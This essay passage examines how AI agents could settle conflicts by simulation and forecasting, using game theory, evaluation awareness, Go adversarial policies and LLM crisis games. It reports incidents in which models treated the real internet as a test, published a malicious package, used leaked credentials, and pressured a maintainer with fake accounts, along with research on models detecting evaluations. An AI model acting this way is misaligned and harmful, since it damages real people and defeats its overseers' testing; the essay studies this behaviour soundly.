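*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments. They would more often fail to coordinate, and they could be trapped by their initial beliefs. For example, an agent that starts out confident that its opponents will back down may choose a policy of always escalating. If it meets opponents who don't back down, it will keep escalating, because it decided in advance not to let such evidence change its policy.

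*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes a partial remedy for agents that discover a possibility they had never thought of. Such an agent revises its initial beliefs to include the new possibility, then reconsiders which plan it should have chosen. This would help an agent that had overlooked a whole type of opponent, but not one that had considered the possibility and badly underestimated its probability.

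### Committing without looking

An agent that would lose bargaining power by simulating its opponent could commit before running the simulation. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, originally argued that a superintelligent AI could escape the problem this way. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The revised post claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

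Two sides that commit without checking what the other is doing can still make incompatible demands. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives the example of two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's commitment.

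Each system could demand 60% unless the other has already made an incompatible commitment. But if A adds this condition and B demands 60% unconditionally, A will back down. Each side can foresee this, so each has a reason to leave the condition out.

A compulsory delay before commitments become binding would give both sides time to notice a clash. But they would still have to decide which side should withdraw, and each would prefer to wait for the other to do so.

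### Making a clash less costly

With safe Pareto improvements, the sides can keep making aggressive demands, but they change what happens if those demands clash, so that neither ends up worse off.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on chicken, in which two players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, as in the token game over the seaway. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. Without payments, the second player would never concede, because swerving is always better for them. But the total of 8 is higher than in any other outcome, and the players can share it by paying each other.

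| First player, second player | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the papers read "dare, swerve", the second player concedes and the first gives back 3, so they end up with 5 and 3 respectively. If both papers read "dare", the players hold a lottery: with probability 5/12 both actually dare, and with probability 7/12 both swerve. Each player's expected payoff is then −2.

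Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the agreement halves both the reward for daring when the other player swerves and the penalty for daring when the other player dares. Neither player therefore has a reason to choose differently from before. If both have already committed to daring, they still clash, but each loses 2 instead of 9.

Settling a war by simulation changes incentives because it removes the losses from fighting but leaves the whole prize at stake. A side that would have backed down to avoid those losses in a real war has less reason to do so.

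Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players sell an outside investor a contract whose value depends on what the players write. With such contracts, safe Pareto improvements exist in essentially every game where the players' total payoff can vary. In tests on randomly generated games, safe improvements were much more common with their extensions, especially payments between the players, than with earlier methods. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to any set of games the players might choose from, and to other ways of ranking outcomes.

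DiGiovanni and colleagues use programs that can renegotiate. Each program makes its usual demand, but if the demands are incompatible and both programs can renegotiate, they propose outcomes that are better than fighting. If their proposals match, they carry out that outcome.

Suppose A demands 69 out of 100 and B demands 40. In a war, A would expect 50 and B 30. If B gave in to A's demand, it would get 31, and if A gave in to B's, it would get 60. The programs could therefore settle on 60 for A and 31 for B. This wastes 9, compared with 20 in a war. B can't gain by demanding more, because it would still get 31 and A would get less.

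Each side must still prefer to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that a side may demand more because it expects the agreement to soften any clash. Others will then refuse to join, so a side may have to show that it would have demanded the same without the agreement. The Center considers two versions of this condition: the side's demand is independent of whether the other side takes part, or it is independent of whether the side expects the other to take part. It is an open question which version the other side would insist on.

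Timing matters for these agreements too. One proposal is that an AI system adopt a surrogate goal, meaning it starts to care about something harmless so that others will threaten that instead of what it really values. If the system is just as likely to give in to the new threats, an opponent loses nothing by switching to them, and carrying them out does less damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that this may work only if the system adopts the goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so a system that rushes to commit could lose the chance to use it.

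### Simulating an earlier version

To try to avoid strategies written to influence it, a simulator could use the programs each side had before anyone proposed the simulation. This would exclude an order that B added last week to impress the simulator. But it wouldn't necessarily exclude strategies a side chose because it expected such a rule.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of the virus example in which the researcher has the agent's original code, and the agent can still modify itself afterwards. The original code determines how the agent will modify itself, so the researcher can predict the change without seeing the modified code. An agent that understands this from the start has a reason to be an agent that will refuse to pay.

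Similarly, a side that expects a future simulator to read its old programs has a reason to make them aggressive from the start. The cutoff would be most useful in the first dispute where anyone applied it, because sides in later disputes would have had time to prepare.

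## Does a simulated agent fight as the real one would?

Even if nobody rewrites a program to influence the verdict, the program may behave differently once it detects that the war is simulated. It has no real ships to lose, and only the verdict is at stake, so it may escalate where it would have yielded in a real war.

In the standoff between two navies, a navy that escalated gained 6 if the other yielded, but each lost 10 if both escalated. Suppose the sides settle the dispute by simulation, and agree to draw lots for the 6 if both simulated navies escalate. Each side then gets 3 on average when both escalate. Escalating brings 3 instead of 0 if the other navy escalates, and 6 instead of 3 if it yields. Agents that know they are simulated will therefore both escalate every time, and the result won't show which navy would have yielded at sea. A side that expected to get 6 from a real standoff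 would reject this agreement.

The sides could agree that each will really give up 10 after a simulated clash. This would restore the original incentives, but also the losses that the simulation was meant to prevent. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's agreement for the game of chicken is a compromise that halves both the rewards and the penalties.

### How sure the agent has to be

An agent may not know whether a fight is real. Let r be its credence, or degree of belief, that it is. As an illustration, suppose that escalating instead of yielding gains the agent's side 6 in a simulation, through a better verdict, and costs it 24 in a real fight. Escalating then changes the side's expected payoff by

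6(1 − r) − 24r = 6 − 30r.

This is positive when r is below 6/(6 + 24) = 0.2, so the agent escalates if it is more than 80% sure that the fight is simulated. If a real escalation lost the agent 240 instead of 24, r would have to be below about 0.024.

The simulation is accurate as long as the agent's credence that the fight is real stays on the same side of the threshold in both settings. A simulator can therefore leave some clues, but not very reliable ones. Suppose the agent starts at 0.5 and then notices a clue that is right 70% of the time. If the clue points to a simulation, the agent's credence falls to 0.3, which is still above the threshold of 0.2, so the agent yields in both simulations and real fights. If the clue is right 90% of the time, the agent's credence can fall to 0.1. The agent then escalates in 90% of simulations and in the 10% of real fights where the clue is wrong.

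An agent that can't tell simulated fights from real ones at all behaves the same way in both, but not necessarily as it would if simulations didn't exist. If nine in ten of the fights it meets are simulated, its credence that a given fight is real is 0.1, and it escalates in all of them, including the real one. The simulation's verdict is then correct, but the existence of simulations has made real wars more destructive.

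### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Philosophers call this kind of doubt self-locating uncertainty. An agent may know everything relevant about the world except which of several individuals it is.

The best-known example is in Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading the message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies.

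The Force can't harm the real Dr. Evil, but Elga argues that he should still surrender. After reading the message, he should think he is equally likely to be Dr. Evil or the duplicate, and his plans aren't worth an even chance of torture.

To show that the chances are equal, Elga considers a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate while he sleeps. The researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and doesn't affect the duplication. Al and the duplicate wake up unable to tell which of them they are. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

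1. The probability of heads is 10%, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. If he found out that he was Al, the probability of heads would still be 10%, because the toss had nothing to do with who he is.
3. If he found out that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, the probability of heads would still be 10%.

By the second and third claims, "tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate" are each nine times as likely as "heads and Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since tails has a total probability of 90%, each has a probability of 45%. "Heads and Al" is one ninth of that, or 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". Adding the 45% and 5% for the two possibilities in which he is Al, Al should be exactly 50% sure that he is Al.

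The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a variant in which the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin landed heads, and only the duplicate if it landed tails. Someone would have woken up in the same state either way, so waking up seems to provide no evidence about the coin. But a person who was 90% sure of being Al in the original case would give "heads and Al" and "tails and duplicate" a probability of 9% each, and so would consider heads as likely as tails after waking up in the variant.

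In *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, Marcoci (2018) compares Elga's reasoning to a famous mistake about a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two that is empty. Many contestants see no reason to switch to the remaining door, although switching wins two times in three.

A conflict simulator doesn't depend on the exact figure of 50%. In the earlier illustration, the agent makes the same choice at any credence above 0.2.

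### Agents that care only about the real world

Dr. Evil surrenders because he fears being tortured. Kovarik and colleagues point out that this threat wouldn't work on an agent that cares only about what happens in the real world, even if the agent is simulated. They think it would be natural for developers to build such agents.

These agents still have a reason to care whether they are simulated, because real people or agents may act on what they do. In the nested prisoner's dilemma, this possibility makes an agent cooperate. When a simulation decides a settlement, the same agent may escalate, because winning in the simulation gets its side a larger share. Uncertainty about being simulated can therefore make an agent more careful or more reckless, depending on how others use the result.

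An agent that cared as much about simulated soldiers as about real ones would fight the same way in a simulation as in reality, so nobody would need to keep it unsure which one it was in. But an opponent could then threaten it with harm to simulated soldiers, much as the Force threatens Dr. Evil.

Elga is uncomfortable with one consequence of the argument. Dr. Evil could have prepared for the message by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each with his exact experiences and each facing torture if it surrendered. He would then think he was probably one of those brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that it would torture for refusing, and Dr. Evil with millions, in what Elga calls a "brain race".

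Extra copies don't necessarily have this effect on an agent that cares only about the real world. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a dispute leads to one real fight or to 100 identical simulations, and the settlement is based on the average of the simulations. The agent might put its chance of being in the real fight at 1 in 101, or about 0.0099. But escalating in a single simulation now gains its side only 0.06, so the threshold for yielding falls to 0.06/24.06, or about 0.0025. The agent's credence is above that threshold, so it yields.

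Some philosophers would say the agent's credence in this example should be 1/2 however many copies exist, because the coin was fair. The agent would yield at that credence too. Kovarik and colleagues show that the disagreement hardly matters in their nested simulations. An agent that has watched, for example, 40 levels makes a decision with exactly that information only once, so most of the competing rules give the same answer.

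### Could an agent always tell?

Kovarik and colleagues consider two objections to the assumption that agents can't distinguish a simulation from reality. One is that an indistinguishable simulation is impossible in principle. For example, someone might hold that a simulated mind can't be conscious, and that a conscious agent knows it is conscious.

They reply that, whatever is true of humans, an AI agent receives all its information about its surroundings as a stream of bits. A simulator could in principle supply the same bits as the real environment, and the agent could run on the same computer in both cases. Even if a conscious AI of human ability could always tell the difference, many simpler agents already go through tests they can't distinguish from real use. An agent could also know exactly how its developers test it and be unsure only whether it is currently in a test. If it found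 out that it was, it would have far fewer beliefs to revise than a person who discovered that the whole universe was a simulation.

The other, practical objection is that a sufficiently capable agent might choose an experiment at random and find something the simulator had failed to reproduce. Kovarik and colleagues take this objection seriously and think whether it holds depends on the agent and the task. It is useful to ask whether some agent is advanced enough to do the task, yet simple enough for a simulation of the task to fool it.

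They give an example where they are confident the method would work. Alice and Bob would each give more to a charity if the other did too. They authorise Cecile, whom both trust, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each gives her a program that reads the results of earlier simulations as a list of numbers and returns the amount to donate. Cecile runs the nested simulations and donates the amounts that the top-level programs return. The programs have no other contact with the world, so if her computer has no security flaws, no program can detect whether its answer will lead to a real donation.

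Now suppose the agents have to send the donations from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts. They can see everything in those accounts, so Cecile has to build convincing copies of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues think it plausible that the difficulty of simulating an agent rises sharply as the agent interacts more with the world.

A war is much more like the bank accounts than the donation program. A military agent might follow satellite images, radio traffic, market prices and messages from allies, and a simulator would have to produce all of them consistently for as long as the war lasted. It would also have to predict how people outside the conflict would answer the agent's questions. Any source the simulator left out would be a clue that the war was simulated, because the agent would expect to have that source in a real war.

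The sides could make the problem easier by giving their agents only a short list of numbers, in real wars as well as in simulations. The simulation would then match how those agents would really fight, but neither side would want to use them in a real war, because agents with so little information would fight badly.

### Do language models recognise tests?

Language model developers have a similar problem because they routinely test models in artificial situations. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test.

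*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes several early findings. Needham and colleagues systematically studied how models distinguish tests from real use in 2025. Another group found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of whether it behaves as intended, and often understood their exact purpose. An earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, remarked without being asked that a task about finding information in documents might be a test.

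*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for this ability inside six models. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell test prompts from prompts typical of real use, using only the models' internal activity. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. In every model, the probe at the best layer scored above 0.7.

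This shows that the models' internal activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models act on it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also reported evaluation awareness in their own models. The paper notes that such reports are hard to compare because some measure what a model represents internally and others measure what it writes or does. Evaluation awareness also appears to increase with model size, which suggests it will not go away by itself.

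### Taking reality for a test

AI models have already made the opposite mistake of taking the real world for a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Two of the models described the real internet as a simulation.

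One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that leaked from one of them to enter a real company's database. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps.

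The other was an internal research model. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, decided it was in a complete replica, and attacked computers belonging to strangers. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

In the third case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had found a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption about the computers it attacked and never described them as simulated.

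Anthropic then replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence, which gives a rough test of the threshold model. The research model's behaviour partly fits it. In replays from the point where it had recognised the company, it backed down within ten actions 5.5% of the time. It never backed down when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always did when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real.

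Mythos 5 fits the model less well. When it was about to commit to its plan, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11% of replays, and stronger signs that the target was real raised this to 88%. But it continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs. In one replay it wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless". Only an unambiguous message that it had reached a live computer on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

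In the threshold model, an agent first estimates whether the fight is real and then decides what to do. In Mythos 5, the decision may have influenced the estimate. Researchers paused the original run and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had settled on the plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did. Anthropic concluded that its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, but couldn't establish what it believed.

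A military agent that made this mistake could fight a real war as if it were another exercise. In the illustration, it would escalate expecting to gain 6, but its side would lose 24. Training it on thousands of simulated wars might make the mistake more likely, since nearly every war it had encountered would have been simulated.

Anthropic also recreated the exercise in an actual simulation and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. This time the models were right, so the experiment can't show how often they would cause such harm in reality. The rates are also probably too high, because the program running the test was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

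Not every unintended action on a real system involves mistaking reality for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups a further set of cases by what the models did, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a restriction on data. None of its four categories is defined by that mistake. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The task was a kind of exercise on a real website, but that is not evidence that the model thought the website was fake.

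### Can an arbiter discount what an agent does in a simulation?

A side that dislikes a verdict could object that its agent fought recklessly only because it knew nothing was at stake. Research on another incident suggests that an arbiter should be cautious about accepting this objection, even if the agent's reasoning mentioned a simulation.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models had targeted real people during its security tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

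Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers and recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

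An arbiter could instead test the objection by running the same battle several times with stronger and weaker signs that it is real. If the agent escalates equally often however strong the signs are, its side can't easily blame the simulation. If the agent yields as the signs get stronger, the objection has some support, but the arbiter still has to decide which run best represents a real war.

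## Can the result be forecast without simulating every move?

An arbiter could forecast the result from each side's record. This would avoid most of the computation, as well as the problem of agents that behave differently in a simulation. A chess fan can be almost certain that the world champion will beat a club player, even if the fan can't predict any of the champion's moves. Two sides that want to divide a prize need only the odds of winning, which may be much easier to predict than the moves.

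The strongest reply to the argument that equals lack the computing power to simulate each other is that a forecaster who only has to say how often A would win can ignore most of the opponent's choices. The theorems on how much computation simulation takes apply to predictors that must get those choices right.

### Elo ratings

Chess players estimate such odds with Elo ratings. If A's rating is r<sub>A</sub> and B's is r<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score is

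1 / (1 + 10<sup>(r<sub>B</sub> − r<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. With a lead of 200 points, this is 1/(1 + 10<sup>−0.5</sup>), or about 76%. Only the difference between the ratings matters. The formula is equivalent to giving each player a strength and setting A's expected score to A's share of the two strengths combined. A 200-point lead means that A is about 3.2 times as strong as B.

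In the dispute over a prize worth 100, A's 60% chance of winning corresponds to a rating lead of about 70 points. Both sides prefer a split to war if it gives A between 50 and 70. If the arbiter divides the prize according to the chances of winning that the ratings imply, both sides will therefore prefer its split to war as long as it estimates A's lead at between 0 and about 147 points.

Two countries rarely fight often enough for anyone to rate their strength from the results, but two AI systems could play thousands of practice contests. If their strength depended predictably on their resources, the arbiter might not need the practice contests.

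### Forecasting strength from computing power

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks learned with AlphaZero, a method in which a program improves by playing against itself and searches ahead through possible moves. Among the best networks for each amount of training, ten times as much computing added about 500 Elo points until play was nearly perfect. Jones's summary is that a player with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two-thirds of the time.

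A very simple game would produce the same figure. Suppose each player draws one random number for each unit of computing power it has, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Jones wonders whether Hex might work similarly, with each player picking the best from a pool of strategies, but allows that the matching figures could be a coincidence.

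Results on small boards also predicted results on larger ones, and the predictions improved quickly as Jones included more board sizes. If conflicts behaved like this, an arbiter could simulate many small ones, each needing little compute, and extrapolate to a war too large to simulate.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same kind of pattern in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. If A and B used C<sub>A</sub> and C<sub>B</sub> units of computing power in training, A's expected score is

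1 / (1 + (C<sub>B</sub>/C<sub>A</sub>)<sup>α</sup>),

where α measures how much computing power matters in that game. They estimated α at 0.55 for both of their games, and at about 1.3 for Jones's results.

| | α | Expected score with twice the computing power | With ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.3 | 71% | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |

Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex is so different, though the games themselves or the design of the networks might be responsible. An arbiter would be just as uncertain about α in a war, where nobody has measured it. If A had ten times B's computing power, A's share of the prize would be 78 under one of these two values and 95 under the other, a difference larger than the cost of war. The formula also compares agents trained by the same method, whereas rival developers would probably use different methods.

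The pattern can reverse. Neumann and Gros (2024) later found, in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, that larger networks played checkers and the board game Oware better only up to a certain size, then got worse. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have predicted continued improvement. Both games tend to converge on a fairly small set of final positions, which therefore appear unusually often in training. The largest networks judged these positions better but judged the more important early positions worse.

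Jones points out a more basic limitation. Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. If three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively, each beats one of the others and loses to the other, so all three end up with the same rating. The formula then gives even odds for every match, although every result is certain.

### A weak player that beats a strong one

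In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether such cycles matter even in a game where skilled play is as varied as in Go. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and can capture a group of stones by enclosing it.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It could run a fixed copy of KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't inspect the network's internal numbers. The adversary trained against this copy, not against itself as AlphaZero programs do, and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

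The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this tactic and trained another adversary, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which the researchers estimate is enough to play far better than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

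The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points under the Elo formula. But the adversary loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. No three ratings can fit these results, because each player usually beats one of the others and loses to the other.

KataGo also estimates its own chance of winning as it plays. In games it lost to the adversary, its estimate was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. An arbiter who stopped such a game halfway and divided the prize using the stronger player's estimate would have given almost all of it to the side that was going to lose.

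The adversary didn't need to simulate KataGo completely. Exact simulation would have repeated KataGo's search each time the adversary considered one of its replies, multiplying the computation by the number of positions KataGo examined. The researchers mostly used a simpler model that assumed KataGo would play without searching. Against a KataGo that examined up to 128 positions per move, exact simulation gave the final adversary no further advantage. It mattered more for an earlier adversary that relied on early passing, which won 88% of games with exact simulation and 15% with the simpler model against a KataGo that examined eight positions per move.

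### Defending against an opponent with a copy

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained the adversary further against a defended KataGo, which raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%. This took 8% as much computing power as the defence. The new attack differed only slightly from the old one.

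KataGo's developer offers an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research. Rings of stones are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it has little data about them. There are also a huge number of possible rings, which differ in size, in the stones inside them and in the groups around them. KataGo therefore has many separate weaknesses, and each adversary finds one or two and stops searching.

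Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. Each defender learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games, but after the last round, the final attacker could beat the final defender 90% of the time. Having the defender examine 65,536 positions per move reduced this to 42%. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move and 4% when the defender examined 4,096. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer didn't remove the weakness either, as an attacker beat the new program in 78% of games.

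Blocking a known attack takes relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. The researchers therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe.

In 2026, the best human players still needed a handicap to beat KataGo in an ordinary game. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July. Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). In the second game, Shin played cautiously to protect this lead.

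A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the strongest Go programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves. The Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) quotes him as saying this works even if the program starts with a nine-stone advantage. He described no particular match, but a Go expert on Wang's team had already beaten a KataGo program that had the same advantage by copying the adversary's method. The same kind of program can therefore be two stones stronger than the best human in one style of game and still lose with a nine-stone advantage in another.

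### Opponents outside the rated population

A rating predicts results against opponents like the ones a player has already met. KataGo's rating came from games against people and programs that were trying to play Go well. An adversary trained on a copy of KataGo is a different kind of opponent, because it searches for positions where KataGo plays worse than its record would predict.

An arbiter who relies on ratings therefore needs to know whether either side has practised against a copy of the other, and that side would want to hide it. Keeping a program's code secret protects it only partly. Without further training, the adversary that had practised on KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People who learned the method from the adversary's games have done much better against a range of programs.

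If the arbiter had KataGo and the adversary, it could play a few complete games between them and see that the adversary usually wins. This would take a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train either program. An arbiter with only their records against other players would expect KataGo to usually win.

But the arbiter would have to prevent further training. In the nine-round experiment, each new defender beat the previous attacker, and in most rounds the next attacker could beat that defender, at least if it searched little. The winner depended largely on who had adapted last, much as in matching pennies, and a rating based on all nine rounds would hide this.

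Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. They suggest that methods developed for poker may be more robust because they are designed to find an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, such a strategy guarantees the game's value even against an opponent who has a copy of it.

### Stopping a simulation early

An arbiter could also combine the two approaches by simulating the first part of a war and estimating the rest. Chess programs similarly look several moves ahead, estimate who is winning in each resulting position, and choose a move accordingly. This works because both players can see the whole board, so a position's value under perfect play doesn't depend on how the players reached it.

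The same method fails in poker, where players hide their cards. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) explain the problem using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 points instead of 1 if either player chose scissors. The first player chooses secretly, then the second player chooses.

In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, rock, paper and scissors all have an average payoff of 0. A program that looked one move ahead and used these equilibrium values would therefore rate all three equally. It might choose rock every time, and an opponent who noticed would win every round with paper.

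It is a mistake to forecast the result as if the opponent's strategy were fixed. In rock-paper-scissors, the position in which the first player has secretly chosen rock is worth 0 only if the opponent has no reason to expect rock more often than in equilibrium. Similarly, if an army has secretly set out for the north pass, the value of its position depends on how often it would have gone south, because the defender uses that frequency to choose which pass to guard.

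Brown and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game at the point where the program stops looking ahead. In the example, only one move remains at that point, so the opponent has three simple strategies. The table shows what the first player gets against each.

| Opponent's strategy | First player has chosen rock | Paper | Scissors |
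|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Always paper | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Always scissors | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The program now looks for the mixture with the best result in its worst row. Choosing each option a third of the time would lose an average of 1/3 to an opponent who always plays rock. Only the 40-40-20 mixture averages 0 in every row, so the program finds the equilibrium without assuming it.

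The opponent must make the same choice in all positions that look the same to it, because otherwise it could respond to cards it can't see. Brown and colleagues prove that if the opponent has enough strategies to choose from, the program's solution is part of an equilibrium of the whole game.

In practice, a few strategies were enough. The poker program let the opponent choose among ten strategies at the end of the first round of betting and four at the end of the second. The four came from altering a basic strategy, for example so that it folded much more often. The opponent chooses separately in each situation it can recognise, so ten options in 100 situations allow 10<sup>100</sup> combinations. The program beat two earlier top programs while running on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Building a player of this strength had previously taken a supercomputer.

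*Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) describes a later version in which every player chooses among prepared strategies. This version was the key technique in Pluribus, the first program to play better than top humans at no-limit Texas hold'em with more than two players. Another common approach replaces the prepared strategies with a value function, a formula or network that estimates what the rest of the game is worth. But as *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) explains, in games with hidden information a position's correct value also depends on the strategies the players used to reach it.

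A conflict simulator could use either method to avoid simulating a whole war, but it would still have to reason about both sides' strategies. Brown and colleagues also began with a rough solution of the entire game, which they used to estimate the value of each continuation. A computer can produce such a solution for poker in advance because the game has fixed rules and clear payoffs, but nobody has one for a war.

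### How well do language models predict each other?

Language models can also make forecasts about an opponent without running it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) measured how well they do this in a tournament of simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

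On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They acted at the same time, and each could see what the other had announced and done in recent turns. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw a description of each action but not the score Payne gave it, which was 0 for a return to the starting position, 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

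| | Forecasts within 50 points | Average error | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 85 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 97 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 149 | 8% |

These figures are hard to judge because they come without a simple baseline, such as always predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action. That baseline might have done almost as well, or much worse. Some errors were also unavoidable, because whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would replace it with a more extreme one.

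The rare large errors often mattered most. In a game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and often did less than it had announced. Gemini noted this pattern and predicted a conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. In another game, Claude was close to victory on the next-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

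GPT-5.2's record was misleading because the model behaved differently when it was running out of time. Its average action scored 78 in games without a deadline and 200 in games with one. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

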